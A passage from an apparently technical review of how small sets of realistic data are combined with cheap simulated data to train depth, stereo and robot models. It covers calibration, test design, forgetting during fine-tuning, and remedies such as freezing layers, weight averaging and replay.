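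Active learning also takes computing time, because the model has to be updated in every round. Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection*, report that training one driving detector can take up to 282 hours on a graphics card, so ten rounds of full retraining could take 2,820 hours. They propose a measure of how similar the objects in a candidate set are to those in the target data, which lets a developer compare selections without training a detector on each. Computing time is a smaller problem for the two-stage method, because each round repeats only the short fine-tuning stage.

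Labelling costs also vary, because a crowded junction may contain a hundred road users to label and an empty road none. In *Just Label What You Need*, Segal, Kumar and colleagues (2021) therefore divided each example's uncertainty by its estimated labelling cost, and they labelled only parts of a scene. They used only real driving data, with a model that detects road users and predicts where they will go.

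For vehicles driving straight ahead, their method cut the error in predicted positions by 21 percent compared with labelling whole scenes at random. Labelling randomly chosen parts of scenes cut it by 15 percent, so most of the gain came from spreading the labels over more scenes. Using uncertainty to choose what to label was more useful for safety. In a test of the car's route planning, the collision rate was 5.0 percent with random scenes, 5.1 percent with random parts of scenes and 4.6 percent with their method.

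### Using realistic data to adjust the simulator

A developer can also use the realistic examples to improve the simulator. This is most useful when several models will train on the simulator's output, because one adjustment helps all of them. Ruah and colleagues note that adjusting the simulator requires a large dataset from the particular site, while methods that correct the training instead can work with less data.

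Their radio example shows how an adjustment can go wrong. Signals reach a phone along several paths, for example off the walls on both sides of a street, and they strengthen or cancel each other depending on how their waves line up. At 28 gigahertz the wavelength is about a centimetre, so if a simulated wall is only a few millimetres out of place, signals that should strengthen each other can cancel instead. A program that adjusts only the walls' reflectivity will then set it to the wrong value to compensate for the error in position.

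Ruah and colleagues instead alternate between estimating the misalignment on each path that best explains the measurements and updating the wall materials to account for it. In a simulated street with one misplaced wall, this greatly reduced the error in predicted signal power, while ignoring the misalignment gave poor results at every signal bandwidth tested. The same risk exists with cameras, since adjusting the simulated lighting to make up for wrong geometry would make the lighting wrong too.

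When there are too few measurements to settle on one simulator setting, the developer can generate training data from several plausible settings, using each in proportion to how well it fits the measurements. This amounts to domain randomisation with ranges set by evidence. Ruah and colleagues found that this approach helped most when real data were scarce.

A third option uses the real examples to correct the training objective. In prediction-powered inference, the network minimises

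error on simulated data + (error on real examples with real labels − error on the same examples with simulated labels).

The part in brackets estimates the bias that the simulator's labels introduce into training. In the basic version, the real examples used to measure this bias cannot also be used to adjust the simulator. A newer version splits the real data into several parts. For each part in turn, it adjusts the simulator on the other parts and measures the bias on that one, so every example serves both purposes. In a test on choosing radio beams, the newer version did best, while adding uncorrected simulated data gave no clear benefit over real data alone. A single correction for the whole site can still make predictions worse than training on real data alone. This happened in a simulated city for phones without a direct line to the base station, where the simulator was least accurate.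 Separate corrections for phones with and without a direct line solved the problem.

A simulator adjusted to suit one perception model may not suit another. In *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) wanted synthetic images on which a detector makes the same safety-relevant mistakes as on real ones, so that developers can trust virtual tests. They paired 90 real KITTI images with synthetic versions and tried 125 combinations of contrast, brightness and sharpness. For one set of synthetic images, the best combination gave 12 to 19 percent fewer mismatches than the worst, depending on the detector. But the best combination was different for each of the three detectors. Cheng and colleagues picked and scored the combinations on the same 90 images, and left new scenes to later work.

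### Testing whether the synthetic data help at all

Some synthetic datasets add nothing, such as the one Schoovaerts and colleagues made for event cameras. Tao and colleagues propose a sequential test with a growing stake, which has a direct version and a faster one that flips signs. Suppose that adding synthetic data to the training set reduces the error on four test scenes by 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1, a total of 0.5. If the synthetic data made no difference, each of these numbers would have been equally likely to have the opposite sign. Three of the 16 possible sign patterns give a total of at least 0.5, so chance alone would produce a result this good 19 percent of the time. This is weak evidence, so more scenes are needed.

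The test processes the scenes in batches. In each batch, it bets repeatedly that a random sign pattern will give a lower total than the real one. If the stake in that batch falls by half, the test ends the batch, carries the remaining stake forward and makes the next batch larger. It accepts the synthetic data once the overall stake has grown tenfold, which limits the chance of wrongly accepting the data to 10 percent if the test's assumptions hold.

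In their most relevant experiment, Tao and colleagues trained networks to predict maps of radio signal strength for city districts. They treated maps from a very detailed ray-tracing simulation as real data, and used the same simulator with fewer reflections and far fewer rays to make 196 simplified datasets. They trained one network on 64 detailed maps, and each of 196 others on those 64 plus 192 maps from a different simplified dataset. When tested on 1,000 other detailed maps, 123 of the 196 networks did better than the one trained only on detailed maps, and 73 did not.

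The faster version of the test identified 57 of the 123 helpful datasets after 50 detailed test maps, while the direct version found 4 after 400. The direct version struggled because a few very large squared errors dominated the score. When the researchers instead scored how well the network predicted the area with good reception, both versions found more than 90 percent of the helpful datasets with 40 test maps. A developer with few realistic scenes should therefore test with a bounded score, such as the pixel error rate, and still expect to need dozens of scenes.

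### Holding examples back

Accuracy on held-out simulated images is a doubtful substitute for accuracy on real ones, as *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026) notes in a study of detectors for industrial parts. Ten real images were enough to raise average precision there from 95.1 to 98.8, so each real image held back for testing was a significant loss to training.

Held-out examples must also be independent of the calibration set. *RoboFin3D* (2026), on robots that sand surfaces, has 768 simulated images of two workpieces, each in 12 positions. Every position appears in 32 images that show different stages of sanding. The researchers kept all 32 images of a position in the same set (training, validation or test), since a random split would have put near-copies of the training images in the test set. The 128 test images therefore show only four positions, so the results are less certain than they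 would be with 128 independent images.

### Choosing the cheap data as well

The realistic examples can also guide what the cheap simulator produces. *Active Generative Simulation* (Ma, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot arms that learn from demonstrations to do tasks such as stacking cubes or hanging a mug. The method uses joint training and outputs movements, but its selection step would work the same way for a perception model.

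They had 10 real demonstrations of each task. They generated 800 simulated demonstrations, with settings spread evenly over four tasks and a range of camera angles, table colours and object positions. They then trained a small control network on a mixture of these and some of the real demonstrations, while a second network, the rater, gave each example a weight. After a number of training steps, they measured the control network's error on held-out real demonstrations and adjusted the rater to reduce it, so examples that helped on real data gained weight. Finally, they averaged the weights within each simulated demonstration and generated new demonstrations with settings close to those with the highest averages.

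Robots trained with these targeted demonstrations completed 58 of 80 real trials, compared with 57 using hand-tuned simulator settings, 26 using only the 10 real demonstrations, and 23 using evenly spread demonstrations. On two of the tasks, increasing the evenly spread demonstrations from 1,600 to 8,000 gave no improvement, and 800 targeted ones did much better. Data chosen with the small network also helped a much larger pre-trained robot model, which completed 52 of 80 trials, compared with 30 using evenly spread data.

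These results are consistent with the finding that breadth helps, because much of the evenly spread data showed other tasks. But they do point to a risk for unseen scenarios, because the rater favours simulated data that reduce the error on a few real demonstrations. Ma, Saxena and colleagues warn that a narrow real dataset can lead to a narrow simulated one. Their method also adjusts only the settings it is given, which did not include lighting or background.

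### An illustrative allocation of 200 scenes

The following plan is an invented example, and its numbers are judgements, not experimental results. A developer has a depth model pre-trained on a cheap simulator and can use at most 200 scenes from a realistic one. Three factors matter most: weather (clear, rain or fog), distance to the main object (near, middle or far) and its material (matt, shiny or transparent). The model may also encounter snow, but the developer leaves it out of fine-tuning to test the model on a new condition.

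The three factors give 27 combinations, nine of which are withheld. If the levels of each factor are numbered 0, 1 and 2 in the order given, the withheld combinations are those whose numbers add up to 1 or 4. For example, a distant transparent object in clear weather is numbered 0, 2 and 2, so it is withheld. The other 18 combinations include every pair of levels from different factors twice, so the model sees fog with transparent objects and fog with distant objects, but some combinations of all three factors are new to it.

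| Use | Scenes | Choice of scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, even coverage | 72 | 4 from each of the 18 combinations |
| Fine-tuning, dangerous cases | 20 | Near-collisions within the 18 combinations |
| Choosing the learning rate and stopping point | 18 | 1 from each of the 18 combinations |
| Test on familiar combinations | 36 | 2 from each of the 18 combinations |
| Test on new combinations | 27 | 3 from each of the 9 withheld combinations |
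| Test on new weather | 27 | Snow, with 3 for each pairing of distance and material |

Most of the fine-tuning scenes cover the combinations of conditions evenly, because a simulator can produce any combination on request and a random sample would contain little fog. Only 20 of the 92 scenes are dangerous cases, to limit false alarms. The developer chooses no scenes by the model's uncertainty, because that would mean rendering many candidates and discarding most of them. With a pool of real recordings, the developer could discard half the pool at random and replace the 20 dangerous cases with scenes from the rest that the model is uncertain about.

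Holding back 90 test scenes leaves fewer for fine-tuning. If error is proportional to the number of examples to the power of −0.25, fine-tuning on all 182 scenes instead of 92 would cut the error by about 16 percent. But with the test scenes, the developer can tell whether the method works on new combinations and in snow. The developer can also use them to check whether the pre-training was worthwhile, by training another model from scratch on the 92 fine-tuning scenes and counting the test scenes on which each model does better. If the two were equally good, the pre-trained model would win on 54 or more of the 90 less than 5 percent of the time. The developer would probably miss a smaller advantage.

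The plan sets aside no scenes for adjusting the cheap simulator, because 200 scenes are few for that purpose and fine-tuning can correct some of the same faults. The developer could also use the 92 fine-tuning scenes to adjust the simulator, but should not use the test scenes for this. Each object model and location should appear in only one row of the table, for the same reason that *RoboFin3D* keeps all the images of a position together.

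Snow may be harder than clear weather for any model, so the developer should compare the errors before and after fine-tuning within each test group rather than across groups. To estimate the error in everyday use, the developer should weight each group's error by how often its conditions occur. Suppose that a model gets 3 percent of pixels wrong in clear weather, 6 percent in rain and 12 percent in fog. The plain average is 7 percent, but if 70 percent of driving is in clear weather, 25 percent in rain and 5 percent in fog, the expected error in use is 4.2 percent.

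## Tests on scenes the fine-tuning data did not cover

The plan for 200 scenes leaves snow out of the fine-tuning data so that the developer can test the model on it. Few published studies include a test like this. *A Survey on Deep Stereo Matching in the Twenties* (2024) notes that fine-tuning often makes a network worse on other kinds of scene, especially when the pre-training set is much larger than the fine-tuning set, and that few researchers have worked on the problem. The most thorough test is in stereo matching and uses real recordings as the calibration set.

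### A stereo network before and after fine-tuning

In *Robust Synthetic-to-Real Transfer for Stereo Matching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two copies of IGEV-Stereo, a network pre-trained on the 35,454 synthetic image pairs of SceneFlow. They fine-tuned one copy on 360 real pairs from KITTI and the other on 213 real pairs from Booster, which shows shiny and transparent indoor objects. They tested each copy on held-out scenes from its own fine-tuning dataset and on the other datasets. The table gives the percentage of pixels whose error exceeds 3 pixels on KITTI, 2 on Middlebury and Booster, and 1 on ETH3D.

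| Network | KITTI 2015 | Middlebury | ETH3D | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning on KITTI | 5.37 | 7.06 | 3.61 | 17.62 |
| After fine-tuning on KITTI | 1.36 | 12.23 | 23.88 | 18.43 |
| Before fine-tuning on Booster | 6.04 | 7.06 | 3.61 | 19.49 |
| After fine-tuning on Booster | 55.44 | 19.78 | 93.31 | 12.88 |

The two "before" rows describe the same network. Their results differ because Zhang and colleagues tested it only on held-out scenes from whichever dataset they used for fine-tuning.

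Fine-tuning on KITTI removed three quarters of the errors on KITTI's street scenes but multiplied the error on ETH3D by more than six. Fine-tuning on Booster cut the error on Booster by a third, but the network was then wrong on more than half of KITTI's pixels and nearly all of ETH3D's. ETH3D's one-pixel threshold may exaggerate the damage, since a network that is consistently off by slightly more than a pixel fails almost everywhere. KITTI counts only errors above 3 pixels, so a strict threshold cannot explain the result there.

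The damage depends on more than the number of scenes in the fine-tuning set. Middlebury is the smallest of these datasets, yet fine-tuning on it lowered the network's error on KITTI 2015 (from 6.04 to 5.01 percent) and Booster (from 17.62 to 15.26 percent), and raised it only on ETH3D (from 3.61 to 4.97 percent). Fine-tuning on ETH3D raised the Middlebury error from 7.06 to 12.31 percent but slightly lowered the KITTI 2015 error. Zhang and colleagues think these losses were milder because neither dataset has many transparent or mirrored surfaces.

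Other networks behaved the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested the released KITTI-tuned weights of eight networks, which got between 14 and 89 percent of ETH3D's pixels wrong. They also fine-tuned CroCo-Stereo, a larger network that had already trained on Middlebury, ETH3D and Booster scenes, on KITTI. Its error rose from 2.62 to 7.83 percent on Middlebury and from 8.30 to 23.12 percent on Booster. This is forgetting in the strict sense, because the network lost accuracy on datasets it had trained on.

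A broader fine-tuning set helps, but only with the conditions it includes. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned IGEV-Stereo on KITTI, Middlebury, ETH3D and Booster together, it did well on all four. The same model's error on DrivingStereo, a set of real driving scenes sorted by weather, was 2.29 percent in sunshine and 8.19 percent in rain.

### Which pixels do the damage

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues ran the pre-trained network on the fine-tuning images and compared its predictions with the true labels. They called a pixel consistent ("easy" below) if the two differed by less than 3 pixels and inconsistent ("hard") otherwise. The hard pixels show what the network had not learned from synthetic data, such as the distance to a sheet of glass. They then fine-tuned new copies of the network on only some of the pixels, using either the true labels or the pre-trained network's predictions.

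| Labels used in fine-tuning | Tuned on KITTI: KITTI 2015 error | Tuned on KITTI: ETH3D error | Tuned on Booster: Booster error | Tuned on Booster: ETH3D error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, all labelled pixels | 1.36 | 23.88 | 12.88 | 93.31 |
| True labels, hard pixels only | 22.01 | 69.88 | 30.25 | 99.24 |
| True labels, easy pixels only | 1.69 | 19.44 | 14.07 | 18.39 |
| True labels, pixels already within 1 pixel | 2.07 | 11.76 | 13.78 | 17.15 |
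| Own predictions, easy pixels only | 3.11 | 3.53 | 14.79 | 3.28 |
| Own predictions, all pixels | 4.37 | 3.34 | 16.74 | 3.56 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a network loses its ability to generalize when it learns new things without enough familiar material alongside them. The copies that trained only on hard pixels did worse than the pre-trained network even on their own dataset. On KITTI 2015, the error rose from 5.37 to 22.01 percent. Leaving out the hard pixels cut the Booster-tuned copy's error on ETH3D from 93.31 to 18.39 percent and kept most of the gain on Booster. Booster has many more surfaces that the synthetic data did not prepare the network for, which would explain why fine-tuning on it did more harm than fine-tuning on KITTI.

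The other conclusion is that networks overfit the fine detail of true labels. On the easy pixels, the true labels and the network's predictions differ by less than 3 pixels. Yet the copy fine-tuned on KITTI with the true labels for these pixels got 19.44 percent of ETH3D's pixels wrong, compared with 3.53 percent for the copy fine-tuned on the predictions. When training used only pixels where the two differed by less than one pixel, the error rates were 11.76 and 3.69 percent.

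Part of this contrast is unsurprising, because a network trained on its own predictions should change little. The experiment shows that corrections of less than a pixel are enough to do damage, but not what about the labels causes it. Errors specific to KITTI's laser scanner are one possible cause, but the same thing happened on Booster, whose labels come from a different method. CFNet, which has a different design, showed both patterns.

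The changes that make synthetic pre-training more robust did little to help at this stage. Altering the two images of each pair differently, much as Chuah and colleagues did, gave the model fine-tuned on KITTI an error of 23.37 percent on ETH3D, compared with 23.88 percent without this change. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such methods remove shortcuts found in rendered images, and that real images cause problems for other reasons.

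### Mixing true labels with the network's own predictions

The simplest remedy, given these results, is to fine-tune on both the true labels and the pre-trained network's predictions. This kept the ETH3D error at 3.64 percent after fine-tuning on KITTI. However, some of the predictions are wrong, so the KITTI 2015 error was 2.75 percent, twice that of ordinary fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues therefore designed a method that adjusts both kinds of label as training goes on. It uses three copies of the pre-trained network:

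- The student trains on the labels and is the copy that the developer keeps.
- The frozen teacher never changes and supplies predictions that represent what pre-training taught.
- The moving teacher follows the student slowly. After each step, its weights become *m* times their old value plus (1 − *m*) times the student's, with *m* between 0 and 1, so it shows roughly what the student has learned so far.

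A pixel counts as hard if the true label and the moving teacher's prediction differ by 3 pixels or more. The method drops the labels of hard pixels with a probability equal to their share of the labelled pixels, so an image that is mostly glass does not dominate training. On the easy pixels, it replaces the true label with a random blend of that label and the moving teacher's prediction, limited to within one pixel of the truth. If the true disparity is 20, the moving teacher predicts 22 and the random weight on the truth is 0.25, the blend is 21.5, which the method limits to 21. The label changes slightly each time the image is used, so the student cannot memorise its detail. The method also discards the frozen teacher's predictions wherever the two teachers disagree by 3 pixels or more, and blends the rest.

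After fine-tuning on KITTI, the student's error was 1.39 percent on KITTI 2015, 7.11 percent on Middlebury and 3.64 percent on ETH3D. It improved on KITTI almost as much as with ordinary fine-tuning and got barely worse on the other datasets. After fine-tuning on Booster, it did better than the pre-trained network on every dataset, including KITTI 2015 (4.71 against 6.04 percent) and ETH3D (2.60 against 3.61 percent). Fine-tuning on difficult indoor scenes can thus improve results on streets if the network does not forget how to match ordinary surfaces.

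When the network was fine-tuned on Booster, adjusting the true labels without the frozen teacher was enough to cut the ETH3D error from 93.31 to 6.11 percent. With fine-tuning on KITTI, the same step left the error at 12.31 percent. Replacing the moving teacher's predictions with random noise left it at 19.79 percent, so blending in those predictions must do more than blur the labels. On KITTI's withheld 2015 scenes, the method was somewhat less accurate than the standard IGEV-Stereo, with an error of 1.72 percent against 1.59. It did help the network trained on all the real datasets at once, reducing its error in the rain from 8.19 to 3.31 percent.

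### Feature distortion

A well-known theory of why fine-tuning harms accuracy on unfamiliar data comes from image classification. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared fine-tuning all of a network's weights with linear probing, which trains only a new output layer. Their networks were pre-trained on real images, and the fine-tuning sets had 20,000 to over a million examples, far more than a typical calibration set.

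The theory divides a network into early layers, which turn an input into features, and an output layer, which combines the features into an answer. For a new task, developers usually replace the output layer with a random one. While the new layer is still wrong, fine-tuning also changes the features to compensate, but only for inputs like those in the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning then fits the output layer to the changed features, so the network gives wrong answers for inputs whose features did not change.

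In a small invented example, a network multiplies two inputs by weights *b*₁ and *b*₂, adds the results and multiplies the sum by an output weight *v*. It should output *x*₁ + *x*₂. Pre-training has given perfect features, *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1, the new output weight starts at 0, and *x*₂ is zero in every fine-tuning scene. Gradient descent on all three weights with tiny steps keeps *b*₁² − *v*² constant, here at 1, and stops when *vb*₁ = 1, at *b*₁ ≈ 1.27 and *v* ≈ 0.79. The weight *b*₂ has not moved, so when *x*₂ = 1 and *x*₁ = 0 the network outputs 0.79 instead of 1. Linear probing changes only *v*, which reaches 1, and the network then gives the correct output for every input.

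Kumar and colleagues proved for linear networks of this kind that the error outside the fine-tuning data stays above a fixed level throughout fine-tuning, however small the learning rate. The level depends on how far the new output layer starts from the right one. This is a reason to train the output layer first and then fine-tune the whole network.

They tested this on ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data, such as satellite images of North America against images of Africa and Europe. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

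| Method | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The theory applies when the pre-trained features are good and the unfamiliar data differ greatly from the fine-tuning data. When the two sets of data were nearly alike, fine-tuning beat linear probing on both. In one test with animal photographs, Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the features by 0.0188 on familiar images and 0.0167 on unfamiliar ones. The difference is small but in the direction the theory predicts. Training the output layer first reduced both figures to about 0.001.

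Feature distortion explains only part of what happened to the stereo networks. In stereo fine-tuning the task stays the same and the network keeps its trained output layer, so the mismatch the theorem depends on is mostly absent, though some distortion can remain. Suppose that in the small example the output weight *v* starts at the correct value of 1 and pre-training has left *b*₁ at 0.8. Fine-tuning on scenes with *x*₁ alone ends at *b*₁ ≈ 0.91 and *v* ≈ 1.09, so the answer for *x*₂ alone is 9 percent too high, less than half the error with a new output layer. But the errors of Zhang and colleagues' copies on ETH3D ranged from 3 to 99 percent depending on the pixels and labels used, and a theory about the starting output layer cannot explain that range because all the copies started from the same weights.

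### Freezing layers

Freezing layers preserves the features they have already learned, so its value depends on the data they learned from. *FoundationStereo* (Wen, Trepte and colleagues, 2025) builds a stereo network around Depth Anything V2. The network's error on Middlebury's real scenes was 3.94 percent when training on synthetic pairs updated that component and 1.97 percent when the component was frozen. The harm came during pre-training, when simulated data overwrote features learned from photographs. *Learning Robust Stereo Matching in the Wild with Selective Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also freezes a vision network, and adds small trainable modules that the network selects according to the image. This cut the error by up to 30 percent compared with ordinary low-rank adaptation.

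The most detailed comparison of which layers to freeze concerns robots. In *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models, one for each of two simulated benchmarks. Both models take images and an instruction and output movements. Each has two vision networks, DINOv2 (which captures shape and depth) and SigLIP (which links images to words), followed by the layers of a language model. The table gives success rates in percent on tasks like those in fine-tuning and on unfamiliar ones.

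| Frozen during fine-tuning | SimplerEnv, familiar | SimplerEnv, unfamiliar | LIBERO, familiar | LIBERO, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5 | 8.9 | 83.0 | 2.5 |
| Both vision networks | 20.0 | 15.0 | 92.0 | 2.3 |
| DINOv2 only | 30.5 | 33.6 | 89.0 | 3.0 |
| SigLIP only | 31.0 | 29.7 | 73.0 | 1.0 |
| Early language layers | 0.0 | 2.2 | 91.0 | 4.5 |
| All language layers | 0.0 | 1.2 | 29.0 | 1.5 |

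Freezing DINOv2 nearly quadrupled success on SimplerEnv's unfamiliar tasks but barely helped on LIBERO's. Freezing the early language layers gave the best result on LIBERO's unfamiliar tasks but left success close to zero on SimplerEnv. Developers therefore have to test which layers to freeze on unfamiliar scenes, rather than choose them from general principles.

A softer version lets every weight change but limits how far it can move from its pre-trained value. Applying the same limit to every layer raised success on SimplerEnv's unfamiliar tasks only from 8.9 to 13.6 percent. Huang, Zhang and colleagues therefore set a tight limit on the vision layers and loosen it gradually towards the later language layers, which raised success by up to 30 percent in their tests.

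### Lower learning rates and stopping early

Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 on Booster, a twentieth of their rate on KITTI, and trained on each Booster pair about 235 times, compared with about 1,100 times for each KITTI pair. The network tuned on Booster still lost far more of its general accuracy than the one tuned on KITTI. The datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison does not measure the effect of the learning rate, but it shows that a lower rate and fewer repetitions do not guarantee that a network keeps its general accuracy.

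Stopping fine-tuning early also has limited benefit. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on other datasets fell near the start of fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues gave fine-tuning an unrealistic advantage by using the unfamiliar test data to choose its learning rate and stopping point. Even so, its average accuracy on that data rose only to 61.3 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for linear probing tuned the same way.

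### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging needs no further training. The developer keeps the pre-trained weights *W*₀ and the fine-tuned weights *W*₁ and uses

*W* = (1 − *α*) *W*₀ + *α* *W*₁,

where *α* is between 0 and 1. In the earlier example with two weights, averaging (0.8, 1.0) and (0.9, 1.1) with *α* = 0.5 gives (0.85, 1.05), which is the same as stopping fine-tuning halfway. In that linear model, averaging can only trade one error against the other. Real networks sometimes do better than this.

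In *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models*, Marincione, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025) tested averaging on NatureLM-audio, a model that identifies animals from recordings. Its developers had fine-tuned a general language model for about two million steps, mostly on animal sounds. NatureLM-audio named species well when asked for either the common or the scientific name, but when asked for both at once it was right only 6 percent of the time on marine mammals and 12 percent on birds. Averaging with *α* at about 0.7 raised these figures to 45 and 63 percent.

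Averaging also helped on 425 recordings of species from families absent from the fine-tuning data. When the model had to choose from 40 names, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.09 to 0.28. In a simpler version with two species, the fine-tuned model seldom confused them but often gave an answer that was not on the list. It could still tell the sounds apart but had lost much of its ability to follow instructions, which the language model still had. A stereo network has no separate instruction-following skill to recover, so the gain may not carry over. The best *α* also changed with the test, from about 0.7 for the double question to about 0.4 for the two species.

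*StereoFactory* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned eleven copies of a stereo network, each on a different synthetic or real dataset, then added the average of their weight changes to the original weights. Averaging all eleven copies was worse than averaging a well-chosen few, because some of the changes conflicted. Searching for the best subset and then weighting the changes separately for different parts of the network gave FoundationStereo an average error of 2.19 over four real benchmarks, compared with 2.88 for the best other merging method. The search took about 3 percent of the time needed to retrain on all the data together. The subset was chosen by its error on ETH3D, one of the four benchmarks, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

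### Replaying the pre-training data

Replay keeps some of the pre-training data in the fine-tuning mixture. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned FoundationStereo for 50,000 steps on ETH3D's real training pairs mixed with all the pre-training data. The share of ETH3D pixels wrong by more than 1 pixel fell from 1.52 to 0.26 percent. The network therefore learned the new data even with replay, but it is unclear whether replay prevented forgetting, because the main results include no test of the fine-tuned network on other benchmarks.

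Replay particularly suits a developer with a cheap simulator, who still has the old data and can make more at little cost. Zhang and colleagues' method is useful when the old data are unavailable, because it uses a frozen teacher in their place. No study here compares the two methods on the same network and the same unfamiliar scenes.

### Large models that learned from the web

Most recent work on forgetting is about vision-language models, which answer questions about images and were pre-trained on text and pictures from the web. Its results are evidence about fine-tuning in general, but only indirect evidence about pre-training on a simulator.

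In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned such models to control robots and repeatedly tested their general skills. One model's score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87 percent to 0.04 percent. Guessing would get about half the answers right, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, and its vision may have deteriorated much less. Mixing the robot data with an equal amount of general question-and-answer data, a form of replay, did not prevent the decline.

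Their remedy was to keep a frozen copy of the original model and let the trainable model use the frozen copy's features. In simulated trials, this raised the average success rate of a robot built on another of the models from 52.5 to 58.4 percent. The gain is much smaller than the loss of general skills, which suggests that a drop in a question-answering score is a poor estimate of the harm to the robot's task.

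Other cases show much smaller losses. *Encode Once, Decode Never* (2026) fine-tuned an audio model to mark when events occur in a recording, and its general score fell only from 63.3 to 60.7 percent. In *Mind the Couch!* (2026), low-rank adaptation to interior design cut a vision-language model's general score from 64.3 to 58.2, but freezing the model and adding small corrections as it runs avoided the loss. *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) took models pre-trained on web data and fine-tuned them on synthetic images. One model improved slightly on synthetic images but not on real ones, and another got worse on both.

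Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, taught large pre-trained robot models simulated tasks one after another by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and learns from whether it succeeded. They trained only low-rank corrections to the weights. They found almost no forgetting, with performance on earlier tasks falling by less than 2 percentage points. On one group of tasks, average success rose from 56.9 to 81.2 percent, and success on tasks the model never practised rose from 51.5 to 57.1 percent.

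All three ingredients were necessary. The table shows what happened when Hu and colleagues changed one at a time.

| Training method | Success on practised tasks | Success on tasks never practised |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 81.2 | 57.1 |
| Supervised learning from demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 1.1 |
| Small network of 12 million weights | 13.1 | 0.0 |
| All weights trained, no low-rank limit | 7.3 | 0.0 |

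The proposed explanation for the first change is that supervised learning pushes the model towards whatever movement the demonstration contains, however low a probability the model had given it. Under reinforcement learning, a movement with a probability of one in a thousand comes up about once in a thousand attempts, so training mostly strengthens or weakens movements the model already makes. Large networks help because a new task's updates interfere less with old knowledge. Low-rank adaptation seems to work by preventing a few layers from changing drastically. A rank-512 correction changed the weights in about as many directions per layer, on average, as full fine-tuning, but caused 0.6 points of forgetting instead of 40.9.

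Because there was so little forgetting to prevent, the usual methods for preventing it mostly slowed learning. On the same tasks, weight averaging reached 66.0 percent success, smaller learning rates for the pre-trained layers reached 69.9 percent, and replaying demonstrations reached 80.2 percent but cut success on the tasks never practised to 49.2 percent.

A depth or stereo model trains on labels, so the recipe does not transfer directly, and the supervised row is the closer comparison. In that row, low-rank adaptation did not protect the large model. The results still resemble those of Zhang and colleagues, whose networks forgot little when the training targets were close to what they already predicted and most when the targets were far away.

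### Starting from a stronger network

Newer stereo models rely less on fine-tuning. *WAVE-Stereo* (2026) notes that networks fine-tuned on a dataset such as KITTI still generalise poorly, and instead trains once on varied data. FoundationStereo, trained without any ETH3D data, had an error of 1.52 percent on that benchmark, lower than four of the nine earlier networks fine-tuned on it. *PromptStereo* (2026) found that training on SceneFlow alone was not enough for Booster's glass and mirrors. With broader training data, its error there was less than half that of the next-best method. A developer can therefore prepare a network for difficult surfaces without the narrow fine-tuning that badly hurt performance in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

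When a strong network still needs adjusting, it may be safest to change it very little. Huang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization of Depth Estimation Foundation Model via Weakly-Supervised Adaptation with Regularization*, adapted a model of the Depth Anything family with low-rank corrections and a penalty for moving far from the pre-trained weights. Each label records only which of two points is nearer, and the rest of the training signal comes from the model's own predictions. They report better accuracy on a range of unfamiliar and deliberately degraded images. Such labels are quick to collect and contain none of the fine detail that Zhang and colleagues' networks overfitted.

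## Robot trials that compare fine-tuning with joint training

Most of the robots below use a policy, a network that takes in camera images and outputs movements, so one set of weights handles both perception and control. Engineers usually train it to imitate demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering the robot through the task. Unless otherwise noted, the calibration set is a small number of real demonstrations. A program generates the simulated ones.

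Joint training has done better in robot trials than in optical flow, where training on two datasets in turn beat mixing them. Robot trials are slow, though, so the evidence comes from far fewer tests.

### Counting successes

In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm push a T-shaped block across a table to a marked position. They gave each policy 20 trials, using the same 20 starting arrangements for every policy. They counted a trial as a success if a human operator would not have adjusted the block's final position.

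If a share *p* of *n* trials succeed, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 14 successes in 20 trials, it is about 10 percentage points. For 20 successes in 20 the formula gives zero, although a robot that never failed in 20 trials may well fail in the next 20. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every true success rate *r* for which

|*p* − *r*| ≤ 1.96 √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*),

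which makes it a 95 percent confidence interval. It runs from 84 to 100 percent for 20 successes in 20, and from 48 to 85 percent for 14 in 20. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a robot that succeeds 70 percent of the time and one that succeeds 80 percent of the time, researchers would need about 290 trials of each. Most of the studies below ran between 20 and 50.

These intervals cover only chance variation in the trial results. Retraining the same network from a different random start might make the robot perform better or worse, and Wei and colleagues' error bars don't include that variation. Wei and colleagues also chose the best of several saved versions of each network, which can favour one that did well by chance.

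### A drone in an unfamiliar corridor

Kang, Belkhale and colleagues (2019) gave an early warning about fine-tuning in *Generalization through Simulation*. They wanted a 27-gram drone to fly along corridors without hitting anything, using one small camera. Their simulator used 3D scans of real buildings, so its images were varied and fairly realistic. But its physics was crude, because the simulated drone moved exactly as commanded, with no drift or air currents.

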